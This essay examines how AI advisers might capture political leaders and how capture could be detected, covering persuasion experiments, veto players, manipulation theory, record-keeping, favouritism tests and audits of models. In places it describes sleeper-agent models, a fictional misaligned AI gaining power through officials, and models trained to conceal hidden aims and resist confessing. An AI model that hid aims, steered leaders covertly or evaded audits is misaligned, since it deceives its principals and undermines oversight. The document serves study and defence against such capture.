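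The evidence that AI advisers could have hidden aims is weaker. Researchers have built "sleeper agents", models that behave normally until a particular signal makes them act differently. These experiments show that a model can hide a disposition that researchers deliberately trained into it, but they can't show that ordinary training would produce an adviser that seeks power. Nobody has yet documented an AI adviser that behaves like Agent-5. Kulveit and colleagues' argument could still hold if every AI adviser were honest.

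## Would winning over a few leaders achieve more than persuading the public?

In the race ending of *AI 2027*, Agent-5 gains power largely by advising cabinet officials, military leaders and members of Congress. A company or foreign government using AI to influence policy could also choose to target either leaders or voters. Leaders are few and can act on advice immediately, but they have rival advisers, promises to keep and colleagues whose agreement they need.

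### One signature or 750,000 votes

Suppose 150 million people vote in a national election and one candidate leads by one percentage point, or 1.5 million votes. Each voter who switches sides narrows the lead by two votes, so erasing it takes 750,000 switches. If one in every hundred people contacted switched, a campaign would have to contact 75 million people, whereas a president can issue a decree alone.

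Persuading one person in a hundred may be optimistic. In *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, Kalla and Broockman (2018) analysed 40 field experiments and ran nine more. They argued that the best estimate of the effect of campaign contact and advertising on Americans' choice of candidate in general elections is zero. Those experiments predate chatbots that can hold a long conversation, but an AI adviser still has far more time with a minister than a campaign has with a voter. It may talk to her in private every day for years and learn which arguments convince her.

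An election gives the winner years of authority over much of what a government does, whereas a decree usually settles one question, and a court or the next president may cancel it. But a company that helped a candidate win would still have to influence her once she took office.

Leaders are also harder to persuade than their small number suggests. A minister who changes her mind about a tax has to explain herself to her party, her donors and the newspapers, while a voter can change his mind without telling anyone. The minister's other advisers may also gain by exposing a rival's bad advice.

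### When several people must agree

In *Veto Players* (2002), the political scientist George Tsebelis calls a person or body whose agreement is needed to change a policy a "veto player". He argues that policy is generally harder to change when there are more veto players and their aims are further apart.

Suppose a new policy needs sign-off from five officials, and an adviser has a 30% chance of winning over each one. If the officials decide independently, the chance of winning over all five is 0.3⁵, or about 0.24%. If they all rely on the same adviser and always decide alike, the chance could be as high as 30%. The table also shows the chances when fewer approvals are enough.

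| Approvals needed | Officials decide independently | Officials always decide alike |
|---|---|---|
| All five | 0.24% | 30% |
| At least three | 16% | 30% |
| Any one | 83% | 30% |

The average is 1.5 approvals in both columns. When the officials all rely on one adviser, either all of them approve or none do, which helps somebody who needs every approval and hurts somebody who needs only one. Real cases would fall between the columns, because even officials who use the same few AI vendors have different interests and staff.

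Anyone who wants to prevent a change needs to persuade only one person with the power to veto it. If a law on AI needed the approval of five officials, and a developer had an independent 0.3 chance of persuading each of them to refuse, the developer would have an 83% chance of stopping the law. Capturing a single leader is therefore much more useful for blocking a policy than for starting one. A misaligned AI might have to win over a whole government to get permission to build robot factories, but one well-placed official could be enough to help it avoid new restrictions.

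A decision that needs several signatures can also have fewer checks than it appears to. According to Tsebelis, five ministers who want much the same thing are little more of an obstacle than one. An AI adviser that gradually brought their views together would weaken a check that still existed on paper, as Wei Zhongxian's faction did at the Ming court. Winning over a leader would achieve the most where a decision has only one veto player to begin with. A dictator may need nobody's agreement, and even an elected president can often order a military operation alone.

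### Do leaders respond as voters do?

The political scientist Joshua Kertzer collected 162 comparisons from studies that ran the same experiment on ordinary citizens and on elites, such as politicians, civil servants and military officers. *Replication of “Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior” by Joshua Kertzer* (Guntermann and Lenz, 2022) reports that the two groups responded significantly differently in only 19 comparisons, or 12%, after he corrected for the number of tests. Taken at face value, this suggests that the same things persuade voters and ministers.

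Guntermann and Lenz doubt that the comparisons can support such a broad conclusion. Of the 139 they considered relevant, the treatment had a significant effect on the public in only 28 and on elites in only 30. If a treatment affects neither group, the two will look alike. In the 30 comparisons where the treatment affected elites, the two groups differed in 19, or 63%. That figure is probably too high, because selecting clear effects on elites favors cases where chance exaggerated the effect. It is better established that elites and the public respond similarly to particular techniques, such as framing, which affected politicians about as much as citizens.

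Kertzer also found that elites and the public held much more similar views on foreign policy once he adjusted for their demographic differences. Marginal Revolution's *Are the elites worse than you think?* (2020) takes his findings to mean that elites argue more from their class and background than from their expertise. If that is right, an adviser might predict many of a minister's opinions without knowing what she has learned in office.

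Leaders can also change policy in response to what they learn. *How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment with 1,818 mayors attending a convention in Brazil. The researchers invited about half, chosen at random, to a 45-minute session on research showing that reminder letters lead more people to pay their taxes. About 38% of the invited mayors came. Between 15 and 24 months later, the researchers asked municipal officials whether they were sending such letters. About 32% of municipalities in the uninvited group were sending them, and attending the session raised the likelihood by 10 percentage points. Roughly 330 mayors attended, so the session led about 33 more municipalities to adopt the policy.

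One policy change for every ten leaders who hear a talk is a large effect. But the policy was cheap and simple, and Brazilian mayors have wide personal authority. A talk would probably do less to change a mayor's mind about closing a hospital.

Hjort and colleagues also tested the beliefs of 764 municipal officials, most of them mayors, directly in an experiment. The officials estimated how much a programme for young children would improve test scores, and some then learned the result of a study. Those who did moved their estimates towards the result on average, and moved them further if the study was large. They showed little sign of favouring results that matched their existing opinion, although about a quarter didn't change their estimates at all. Hjort and colleagues note that other research on policy professionals, including work by Eva Vivalt and Aidan Coville, has also found that they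 update their beliefs substantially.

This is encouraging if the evidence is sound, but less reassuring as a defence against capture. The researchers couldn't rule out that a recommendation without evidence would have worked just as well. The session took place at a convention run by a municipal association that many mayors trusted. If the mayors responded mainly to the source, a trusted AI adviser might have persuaded them equally well with bad research.

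### AI against expert persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at the University of Oxford, the UK AI Security Institute and other institutions, is the most thorough test of AI persuasion so far. It covers 18,978 conversations with 6,923 paid online participants. In the experiments on opinion, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text with an AI or a human persuader, and then rated their agreement again. They weren't told which they were talking to, and a typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. The AI persuaders were leading models from several companies, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4.

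The human persuaders had strong incentives, with prizes of up to £1,000 for the best in most groups. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They chose the topics and had about eight hours of paid preparation. The table shows how far each group moved opinion compared with a chat about a neutral subject.

| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion | AI's lead over them |
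|---|---|---|
| Ordinary participants | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |

Many of the debaters came back for eight hours of coaching, in which they practised against the AI and saw what it would have written in their place. The AI still beat them by 4.1 points afterwards.

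The AI's advantage seems to have come from how much it wrote. It answered almost instantly with an average of 294 words, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. These limits also cut the checkable claims it made per conversation from about 37 to 12. False claims were about as persuasive as true ones, and participants mostly could not tell them apart.

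In a separate experiment, participants could donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, talking to the AI raised the average gift by 21p, and talking to a professional canvasser raised it by 7p. But the AI's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, and the researchers could no longer detect any effect on donations after four and a half months.

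These results may not carry over to leaders. The participants had volunteered to chat with strangers, had little at stake in the questions they discussed, and would not be held to their answers. The AI's lead was also smaller for relatively well-informed participants (5.4 points) than for poorly informed ones (7.0). A finance minister probably knows more about tax than almost anyone in the experiment, though she may know no more than they did about subjects outside her field.

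How a leader receives advice also matters. A minister who chats with an AI system at length could face 37 claims in a quarter of an hour. If the system only writes her two-page briefings, she won't face that many so quickly, and the system may lose the advantage it had over the debaters.

Other differences could make a leader easier to persuade. Daily conversations might renew an effect that would otherwise fade, and she may trust a system that has helped her for months more than she would trust a stranger. Hackenburg and colleagues tested neither possibility. They also instructed the models to persuade, as a developer or an outsider might, so the experiments don't show that a model would try to persuade anyone for its own aims.

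Specialists disagree about how much persuasion would matter even in the narrower setting of decisions inside AI companies. Levy, Yang and Pelrine surveyed eight researchers for the research organisation FAR.AI, and the researchers' estimates varied widely (*AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control*, 2026).

### Would AI advisers matter more than today's biased experts?

A commenter on *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* doubted that AI advisers would be much worse than the experts leaders already have. Those experts are often biased too, but they influence leaders without controlling them. The commenter expected the same of AI advisers, unless the world became so confusing that leaders couldn't understand it even with help from advisers who disagreed with one another. The commenter also asked what catastrophic decision an AI could bring about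 that a human adviser could not.

The essay's author replied that an AI system would be a leader's assistant as well as an expert. It would summarise the documents and conversations she might otherwise use to check its advice, and it could do the same for many other leaders. The author thought that many smaller decisions, such as dismissing the one person who would have warned her, could add up to a catastrophe, but had no particular catastrophic decision in mind.

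The commenter turned out to have in mind a weaker system than the essay's AI. The commenter accepted that leaders would be strongly tempted to defer to the more capable system on every question of strategy, but argued that "persuasion" was the wrong name for the problem because they would be deferring to its competence.

The choice of word affects which evidence is relevant. If leaders defer to an AI because its advice has been good, an experiment on changing a stranger's mind in 14 minutes does not test that deference. A better experiment would give officials months of sound advice on real work, then add a few bad recommendations and count how many they accepted.

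The commenter also expected developers to control what their models say on the biggest questions, such as whether AI systems are misaligned. This would make it harder for a misaligned model to mislead leaders on those questions, but it would give the developer that influence. Hackenburg and colleagues raise a similar concern about persuading the public, since a company that decides which positions its models will argue for could give one side an advantage even if both sides use the same model.

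### Working on leaders and the public together

Leaders need public support, but they can also create it. According to PoliSciData's summary of field experiments that David Broockman and Daniel Butler published in 2017, legislators may be able to shift voters' attitudes by announcing a position, even without giving reasons. Voters didn't think less of legislators for taking positions the voters disagreed with. An adviser who wins over a legislator may therefore also win over some of her constituents.

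In *Polarization by Design*, Kunievsky (2025) models a ruling group that needs majority support for its policies and can pay to change public opinion. The cost rises faster than the size of the change. If it rises with the square, for instance, moving support from 40% to 50% costs 100 times as much as moving it from 49% to 50%. The group doesn't know which policy it will want next year, so any change it pays for moves opinion towards an even split, where changing direction later would be cheap. Cheaper persuasion through AI speeds up this shift. If two opposed groups take turns in power, each may prefer to push opinion so far to one side that the other can't easily reverse it.

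The model is purely theoretical and reduces public opinion to a single number. But it suggests that capturing a leader would achieve more in an evenly divided country, where she would need to persuade very few people to pass her adviser's policy. In a country where 80% of people opposed that policy, an adviser who had completely captured her might still fail.

An adviser can also exploit a leader's dependence on the public without changing any voter's mind, by misrepresenting to her what voters think. AI systems already help report public opinion, as Consult did when it sorted responses to the British water review. On a well-known issue, a leader can check an AI system's account against opinion polls, but few pollsters ask about water regulation.

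## How can capture be told from good advice, and noticed?

A leader who doubts an AI system's account of public opinion can look for a poll, but she will find it harder to tell whether the system has captured her. How often she follows its advice is a poor guide, because a leader should usually follow an excellent adviser.

Suppose a minister makes 200 decisions a year with an AI system's help. An honest system might give her advice worth taking on 195 of them. Another system might be just as good except on the four decisions that affect its developer's business, where it steers her towards the developer's interest. She could easily accept 195 recommendations from either system, so to tell them apart, someone would have to look at which recommendations she accepted and how the system persuaded her.

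### Could the principal inspect the reasons?

*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing someone's decisions by exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. An influence is covert if the person isn't aware of it and couldn't easily notice it by trying. Persuasion instead offers reasons that the person can evaluate.

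On their account, some ways of steering a choice aren't manipulative. A nutrition label isn't, because it helps shoppers think. A cafeteria that puts healthy food at eye level plausibly is manipulative, because the placement influences people without their noticing. By the same reasoning, an AI system that prints the cost beside each option isn't manipulating a minister. It probably is if it lists the option it favours first because she tends to pick whatever comes first, even if that option is the best one.

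Susser and colleagues argue that manipulation harms people even when it leads them to their own goals, because it damages the way they decide. Manipulation therefore isn't the same as capture. A well-meaning adviser could manipulate a minister into decisions that serve the minister's own aims. An AI system could also slant her decisions by accident, which isn't manipulation on their definition because nobody intended it.

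*Autonomy and online manipulation*, a reply to Susser and colleagues, argues that manipulation doesn't necessarily reduce a person's autonomy, and that researchers need to test whether it does. So an investigator who finds one slanted paragraph in a minister's briefing would also need evidence that it changed what the minister did.

A skilled adviser can pass inspection by giving reasons that are true, easy to check and carefully selected, as the prosecutor did in the model of persuasion. So the minister also needs a way to hear the reasons the adviser left out.

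### Could she challenge and dismiss the adviser?

The philosopher Philip Pettit argues that a person is unfree if someone else has the power to interfere in her choices at will, even if they never use it. He calls this power domination. In *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society* (Pettit 2024), he imagines a person facing several open doors and a doorkeeper who could shut any of them. She can go where she likes, but only while the doorkeeper lets her. Roman republicans held that even a slave with a kindly master was unfree for this reason. Pettit counts misrepresenting an option as interference, as well as removing or penalizing it.

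An AI system that writes all of a minister's briefings could misrepresent her options at any time. On Pettit's view, the system or whoever controls it may dominate her even if every briefing is accurate.

Pettit writes mainly about citizens, workers and spouses, so his remedies need adapting for leaders. He wants citizens to be able to contest what their government does, for example through courts and independent media, and to choose who holds office. A minister advised by an AI system would need sources of information that it doesn't filter, a way for complaints about it to reach her, and the ability to replace it without too much expense or disruption.

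The researchers who told Brazilian mayors about tax reminder letters were clearly giving advice. They presented the evidence behind the policy, and the mayors could ask anyone else about it and lost nothing by ignoring it.

If the official history is right, Wei Zhongxian's hold on the Tianqi Emperor was capture. The emperor could legally have dismissed Wei with a single order, but that power was of little use while Wei's allies controlled which accusations the emperor heard.

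President Trump's reported question to Grok about Venezuela is harder to classify. Grok gave a reason for its forecast, that Venezuelans disliked Nicolás Maduro, which any aide could have checked. A president also has intelligence agencies that can contradict a chatbot, and he can stop using it. On that evidence, Grok's answer was ordinary advice, but the public accounts don't show whether he asked anyone to challenge the forecast.

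### When the adviser is right but irreplaceable

Suppose a ministry's AI system has been right for ten years, gives reasons for its advice and has everyone's trust. The system hasn't captured the minister, because her decisions serve her own aims. She can read its reasons, although few people are left who could spot a bad one. But she can't stop using the system, because the officials who used to do its work have retired and no other system has worked with the ministry's files.

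Pettit's argument implies that she is in the position of the slave with a kindly master, because she depends on the system staying good and cannot make it do so. Her dependence could suddenly become capture if the developer updated the system, if an outsider tampered with it, or if it was misaligned and had been waiting to betray her on a sufficiently important decision.

People can depend on surgeons and pilots without losing their freedom, because a patient can usually find another surgeon, and courts and licensing bodies can punish a bad one. A minister who depends on an AI adviser may not have these protections. Pettit holds that only an agent with a will of its own can dominate someone, and an AI system may not be one. If it isn't, the power belongs to whoever can alter the system, and the minister depends on their goodwill instead.

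Susser and colleagues quote the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, who wanted to choose his own furniture and write his own lectures even if an expert could do it better. A minister's wish to decide for herself matters less, because her mistakes harm other people. Citizens may care more about whether a bridge is safe than whether she made the decision herself. Their stronger complaint would be that they can't vote out the AI system as they can the minister.

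She can avoid this position and still take good advice by paying to keep some staff who know how to do the work, giving a second system access to the files, and occasionally practising without the main system. The Pentagon's slow move off Claude is a reason to start early.

### Signs of lost independence in Claude conversations

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of lost independence in 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic. *Who's in Charge?* defines a person as disempowered to the extent that her beliefs are false, her value judgements aren't really her own, or her actions don't fit her values.

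They give the example of someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An AI could convince him that the forest is only scrubland. It could press him to rank economic needs above the environment when that isn't what he believes. Or it could draft a public comment for him that misstates his position. A minister could face the same problems in a summary, a conversation and a draft speech.

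A transcript rarely shows what a person truly values, so the researchers mainly measured the potential for harm. Claude models screened the conversations and rated the relevant ones from "none" to "severe".

| What the AI might distort | Example of a severe case | Severe potential | Signs of actual harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | The AI confirms a delusion | 0.076% of conversations | 0.048% |
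| Value judgements | The user trusts only the AI's ethical guidance | Between 0.01% and 0.1% | None found |
| Actions | The user hands over many decisions in different areas of life | Between 0.01% and 0.1% | 0.018% |

The last column includes conversations with moderate or severe potential. It probably understates the harm, because people who regret following a chatbot's advice may never return to say so. Moderate or severe potential was more common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle (about 8%) than in those about software development (below 1%).

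Sharma and colleagues stress that deferring to an AI isn't disempowering in itself, just as patients may sensibly defer to doctors. They also found that, among conversations users had rated, those with moderate or severe disempowerment potential received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than the baseline. A minister's satisfaction with her AI system is therefore weak evidence that the system is good for her.

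The study can't show how often leaders lose their independence, because it covered consumer accounts and didn't identify officials. It also examined each conversation separately, so it would have missed a slant that emerged only over two years of briefings. It didn't assess whose aims the influence served. For example, an AI that confirms a user's delusion may harm him without benefiting its developer, an outsider or itself.

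Claude's ratings were within one level of human ratings more than 95% of the time, but the scale has only four levels, so a rating that is one level off could mistake a moderate case for a severe one. The method could still be useful to governments because it summarises patterns without anyone having to read a particular person's conversations. A ministry could apply it to its own system if it kept the conversations.

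### What the logs would have to contain

Under the US National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials* (2026), whether federal agencies have to keep such conversations depends on circumstances such as whether officials relied on the answer in a decision, circulated it or saved it in an agency system. Using a chatbot doesn't automatically create a federal record, and an answer that stays on the servers of ChatGPT or Claude isn't necessarily one.

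These rules could leave out much of what an investigator would need. Research results that an official never uses are probably not records, yet they could show which options she saw and rejected. Agencies are also allowed to destroy an "intermediary" record, one used to create a later record, as soon as the later one exists. A department might therefore keep a minister's final briefing and lawfully delete the exchange that produced it.

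The guidance covers only the Federal Records Act, so it doesn't settle what the president must keep under the separate law on presidential records. MeriTalk reports that Jamie Raskin and Robert Garcia also asked in their letter how the White House logs, audits and monitors its staff's use of chatbots.

Investigators of capture would need a log of the system's instructions, the model version and the documents the system read, as well as the questions and answers. The transport minister's log would contain a one-line mention of cracks, but investigators would need the third inspection report to see how much that line left out.

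A ministry's records staff could keep the logs, and an inspector general, a court or a legislature with subpoena power could examine them. The logs would not include conversations on a private phone, or anything an aide learned from a chatbot and repeated aloud. They could also raise false alarms. A minister who types "give me the best case for closing the bridge" may be testing an argument she rejects, but someone reading the log could think she wanted support for it.

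### Changing one name in the question

An investigator can test an AI system for favouritism by asking the same question twice and changing only who would benefit. Suppose a ministry's staff write two equally good bids for a software contract, attribute one to the AI system's developer and the other to a rival, and ask the system to choose one. They then swap the names and ask again, and repeat this with 40 different pairs of bids. If the names made no difference, the developer's bid would win about half the time. If it won 30 or more of 40 independent choices, chance would be unlikely to explain the result, since a fair coin gives 30 or more heads in 40 tosses only about one time in 900.

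Other swaps could test for other beneficiaries. The staff could look for an outsider's influence by changing which country would gain from a border settlement. They could look for an aim of the system's own by asking whether to replace the ministry's AI system, then asking the same about the ministry's payroll software. The study of AI advice on foreign policy crises similarly compared the advice that models gave to different countries.

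Anyone with access to the same version of the system can run these tests, including a minister's aide. Journalists can run them on public chatbots. But the tests reveal only the kinds of favouritism that somebody thinks to test for, and they may miss a slant that appears only when the system recognises the minister. They can also make knowledge look like bias. If a company has a poor record of finishing projects, a good adviser should treat its name as relevant. Invented company names would avoid this problem but would also hide any favouritism towards the real companies.

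Asking a rival developer's model the same question is quicker, but a disagreement doesn't show which model is slanted, and both models may make the same errors.

### Tracing AI wording into speeches

Journalists and opposition parties usually can't see a minister's logs, but they can read her speeches. *Detecting undisclosed LLM-generated content in parliamentary texts* (2026) is about finding AI writing that politicians haven't acknowledged.

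Even an accurate detector can lead to many false accusations. Suppose AI wrote 100 of 1,000 speeches, and a detector flags 95% of those but also 5% of the speeches that people wrote. It will flag 95 AI speeches and 45 human ones, so people will have written about a third of the flagged speeches. These figures are invented, but with any such detector, the share of false flags rises as AI writing becomes rarer.

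People may also pick up AI phrases without using AI. *Model Misalignment and Language Change* (2025) compared the use of AI-associated words and ordinary synonyms, such as "understand", in unscripted spoken English and reported traces of AI-associated language.

Wording is better evidence when investigators have the AI's draft. If an unusual sentence appears in a logged draft and then in a minister's speech, it is hard to explain as a general change in how people write. But the minister may have used it only to better express a policy she chose years ago. Comparing wording would also miss cases where an AI system changed the policy but a human wrote the speech.

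### Comparing decisions with aims

Before she starts using an AI system, a minister could write down her aims, including how much she wants to spend and which risks she would accept. A year later, she or a parliamentary committee could compare her decisions with the list. If she had departed from it mainly where the system's developer or a foreign government stood to gain, that would be suspicious. Departures with no such pattern would more likely reflect compromise or experience.

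This comparison would miss capture if the adviser had changed the leader's aims before she wrote them down. It would also raise many false alarms, because politicians break promises for many reasons and some never meant to keep them.

A stronger method is to compare decisions officials make with AI advice to similar decisions they make without it. Suppose officials without advice approve half of their departments' requests to buy more AI services. An inspector suspects that the AI system's advice raises this to 60%, which would benefit the system's developer. To test this, she randomly chooses which requests officials will decide with the advice.

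She needs enough decisions to distinguish a real increase from luck. Suppose she accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm if the advice has no effect, and a 20% risk of missing an increase to 60%. Standard statistical tables turn these risks into the numbers 1.96 and 0.84. The number of decisions she needs in each group is roughly

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.4) ÷ 0.1² ≈ 384.

A slightly more exact formula gives 388, so she needs roughly 390 decisions with advice and 390 without. The table shows how long this would take for one leader who makes two such decisions a week, and for 200 officials who each make two a month.

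| Approval rate with AI advice (50% without) | Decisions needed in each group | One leader | 200 officials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52% | 9,800 | 188 years | 4 years |
| 55% | 1,560 | 30 years | 8 months |
| 60% | 390 | 7.5 years | 2 months |
| 80% | 40 | 9 months | 1 week |

Few leaders make two comparable decisions a week, and none could randomly pick which wars to consider without advice. Decision counts are therefore useful mainly for finding a slant that affects a whole administration. They could easily miss one captured minister, because her decisions would barely change the average. The table also assumes that officials decide independently. If they copy one another, the inspector will need more decisions.

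An increase to 60% wouldn't prove capture, because the system might have helped officials recognise useful purchases they used to reject. The inspector would have to find out whether the extra purchases were worth the money. If she tested 20 topics on which the advice had no effect, she should still expect about one false alarm.

### Searching a model for hidden aims

The inspector already suspected the developer, whereas audits for hidden objectives are meant to find an aim that nobody suspects yet. To test such audits, researchers train a model to have a secret aim, then see whether investigators who don't know the aim can find it. In a 2025 exercise, three of four human teams found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

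Sheshadri and colleagues created 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour between them, and trained the models not to confess. Some of the behaviours would be dangerous in an adviser, such as a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, scepticism about specific laws to regulate AI, and deference to users who were wrong.

Another AI, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. With ordinary conversation alone, at least one guess was right in 35.5% of investigations. With the most effective tool, this rose to 58.0%. That tool used a further AI to write many varied openings for a piece of text, which the model then continued.

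The right tool could make a large difference. In one model trained to oppose AI regulation, the investigator found the slant in 1 of 16 attempts through conversation, but in 15 of 16 with the text-continuation tool. Success also depended on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. The hardest models to investigate had learned it from example conversations and then had particularly effective training against confessing. The investigator succeeded with these models only 22.2% of the time on average, and no tool improved on ordinary conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points.

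Future audits might do better than these results suggest, because they could use a more capable investigator than Haiku 4.5. They might also do worse, because the researchers planted each behaviour with narrow training, which may leave clearer traces than an aim that developed gradually. Nearly all the main results come from versions of one model, Llama 3.3 70B.

A developer or a government's own AI specialists could run audits like these. The most effective tools don't require access to a model's internal workings, though some need more control over its input than a chat window gives. A ministry should ask for that control before it signs a contract.

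False alarms would be a serious problem. Sheshadri and colleagues counted an attempt as a success if any of its ten guesses was right, which they could do because they knew the answer. A ministry's auditor would not know which of the ten guesses, if any, was right. One tool, which altered a model's internal activity to make it more honest, often led models to admit to faults they didn't have.

An audit of the model could miss a slant that came from outside the model. The ministry's operator might have added instructions that favour one supplier, or an outsider might have planted false documents where the system looks for evidence. The minister's aide might be writing leading questions for her. The auditor would have to test the system as the minister uses it, with the same instructions, documents and questions.

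## Do devil's advocates and red teams protect leaders?

An audit may miss an AI adviser's hidden aim, but a leader can have someone challenge its advice before she acts on it. The critic only has to find an error and convince her that it matters, without needing to know whether the error serves the developer, an outsider, the AI system itself or nobody.

### Three ways to organise disagreement

A devil's advocate argues against the favoured view, whether or not he believes his own argument. A red team attacks a plan, often by playing the enemy. In an American war game in 2002, the retired Marine general Paul Van Riper commanded the opposing side and sank 16 simulated warships in a surprise attack. Thousands of troops were waiting to carry out the rest of the exercise, so the organisers refloated the ships and restricted his tactics, and he stepped down in protest. A red team can't protect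 leaders if the planners can overturn its results.

The political scientist Alexander George proposed a third design, "multiple advocacy", in 1972. It uses advisers who already disagree, such as the heads of rival departments, and has a neutral manager make sure the president hears a fair contest between them. The manager has to notice when one side lacks staff, information or access, and make up the difference. George wanted the national security adviser to be the manager, but without also recommending policies or speaking for the president in public. Henry Kissinger managed President Nixon's options while pushing his own, the combination George warned against. The design's weakness is that a manager with no policies to promote may lack the influence to make powerful departments cooperate.

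### Does it matter whether the critic means it?

In a typical experiment on devil's advocacy, people read a business problem and an expert's recommendation, and some also read a critique of the recommendation before making their own judgement. Charles Schwenk combined the results of such experiments in 1990. According to De Dreu and Weingart (2003), he found that individuals exposed to a devil's advocate made better judgements. Valacich and Schwenk, in *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects*, report that past research also favoured dialectical inquiry, in which the critic presents a rival plan based on opposite assumptions. Both techniques did better than relying on an unchallenged expert.

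These experiments didn't test whether a sincere opponent would have done better still, but Charlan Nemeth and her co-authors did in 2001. Participants discussed how much compensation to award in a case, and each learned that two others shared her preference for a low award. Spirituality & Health's *How to make the best decisions* (2018) describes a fourth person who sometimes argued for a high one. Some participants believed this was his real opinion, while others knew the experimenter had asked him to play devil's advocate. He made the same arguments in both cases.

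Participants who faced sincere dissent produced more original thoughts about the case, while those who faced the devil's advocate mostly thought of further support for what they already believed. In a second experiment, Nemeth and her co-authors measured the number and quality of people's solutions. The sincere dissenter again helped more than an assigned one, even when people knew that the devil's advocate privately agreed with his assigned position. An interview in Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making* suggests this is because people can't really argue with someone who is pretending.

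More original thoughts don't guarantee a better decision, and none of the participants was running a government. Sincere disagreement also has drawbacks. When De Dreu and Weingart pooled studies of working teams, those with more conflict over their tasks tended to perform worse, though poor performance may have caused the conflict. The evidence suggests that an assigned critic is better than none, but that a minister should first hear from an official who really opposes her plan, if she knows of one.

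### Israel's devil's advocates

Israel has used an assigned critic for half a century. In October 1973 Egypt and Syria attacked while Israeli military intelligence, known as Aman, still thought war unlikely. The following year Aman set up a department to challenge its own assessments.

The department has unusual access to leaders. In *Lessons from Israel's Intelligence Reforms* (2007), Kuperwasser writes that it sends its memos directly to the head of Aman and all major decision-makers, criticises analysts' papers, and examines dangers that the defence establishment considers unlikely. Individual analysts can also write "different opinion" memos without criticism from senior officers, but they seldom do, which Kuperwasser suggests may be because the official assessment already includes their views. Until 2006 he ran the research division whose work the department criticises, so he may have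 thought the division was more open to dissent than his junior analysts did.

In September 2023 the head of the Israeli military's devil's advocate unit warned four times that Hamas would soon start a confrontation, according to The Times of Israel's *Head of IDF Devil's Advocate Unit tried repeatedly in September to warn*. He sent notes to military and political decision-makers on the 21st and 26th, and made the same case at two meetings, one with the head of military intelligence. Hamas attacked on 7 October. The account relies on a letter he wrote that December, when he had reason to emphasise his warnings. He based the warnings on Israel's talks with Saudi Arabia and the recovery of the Palestinian Authority, and the published extracts don't show that he predicted a mass invasion.

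Hanauer and Connell's *Political Priorities, Poor Intelligence Tradecraft, and the Suppression of Dissenting Views* (2024) quotes an email in which a sergeant in Unit 8200, which intercepts communications, warned that Hamas had already practised its invasion plan. A lieutenant colonel answered the sergeant's warnings with "It sounds imaginary to me." The sergeant's evidence was more specific than the general argument made by the unit's head, but the sergeant had little rank and lacked the head's access. Israel National News' *Gaza intelligence officer's explosive defense revealed* (2026) reports that the non-commissioned officer who had raised the alarm was not invited to a discussion meant to challenge assumptions about Hamas. The article is about an officer who is contesting the army's decision to blame him, so the full story may be more complicated.

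TRT World's *Israel's army chief calls for 'systemic' probe into October 7 'failures'* reports that the army's expert committee concluded that units already held "high-quality and exceptional intelligence" but that the army hadn't raised its readiness. Roll (2025), in *Who Should Provide Israel with Strategic Warning?*, adds that no senior figure had spent months pressing a different view, whereas one had in 1973. No public inquiry appears to have established what the recipients did with the unit's two notes.

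Officials may have learned to ignore the devil's advocate unit in Aman, Israel's military intelligence directorate. Al Majalla argues that a unit whose job is to contradict good analysts will usually be wrong, so officials stop listening. If the analysts are right 19 times out of 20, a unit that always contradicts them is wrong just as often. Al Majalla also points out that the unit works from the same information as the analysts. A book by three intelligence specialists, reviewed in INSS's *Intelligence Supervision*, proposes judging the unit by whether it makes analysts compete over how to interpret the evidence. The book also finds that the unit is more effective when the head of Aman trusts its director, which is a weakness if the head of Aman is the person who most needs correcting.

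Ordinary disagreement between colleagues may work better than a special office for dissent. In JNS's *I was caught by surprise on Oct. 7*, a former head of Aman's Lebanon branch says that a network of analysts and collectors challenged one another's views of Hezbollah, but that Israel relied on a small group to understand Hamas. His comparison favors his own branch over one that failed, but his explanation fits Nemeth's results.

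After the 1973 war, the CIA's director, William Colby, proposed a similar office in the United States, but nothing concrete came of it at the time, according to Marchio's *Instituting Devil's Advocacy in IC Analysis after the Arab-Israeli War*. The CIA created its "Red Cell" after the attacks of September 2001, but a year later US intelligence agencies still produced their mistaken estimate on Iraq's weapons.

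### Kennedy's two crises

The best-known argument for organised dissent comes from the failed Bay of Pigs invasion. In April 1961 John F. Kennedy let some 1,400 Cuban exiles invade Cuba, where Fidel Castro's forces defeated them within three days. The CIA officials who had planned the landing also told Kennedy how likely it was to succeed, and they kept the plan from the agency's analysts. The military chiefs gave it a "fair" chance, but the officer who drafted that assessment later said he had meant odds of about three to one against. Kennedy's aide Arthur Schlesinger objected in memos but said little in the meetings.

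In October 1962, after American aircraft photographed Soviet missiles in Cuba, Kennedy assembled a group of advisers later called ExComm. He stayed away from some of its early meetings so that people would speak freely. Groups of advisers wrote rival plans for an air strike and a blockade, then criticised each other's drafts. Kennedy chose the blockade, and the Soviet Union withdrew the missiles. The psychologist Irving Janis made the contrast with the Bay of Pigs invasion famous in *Victims of Groupthink* (1972), in which he blamed the decision to invade on a group that valued agreement too highly.

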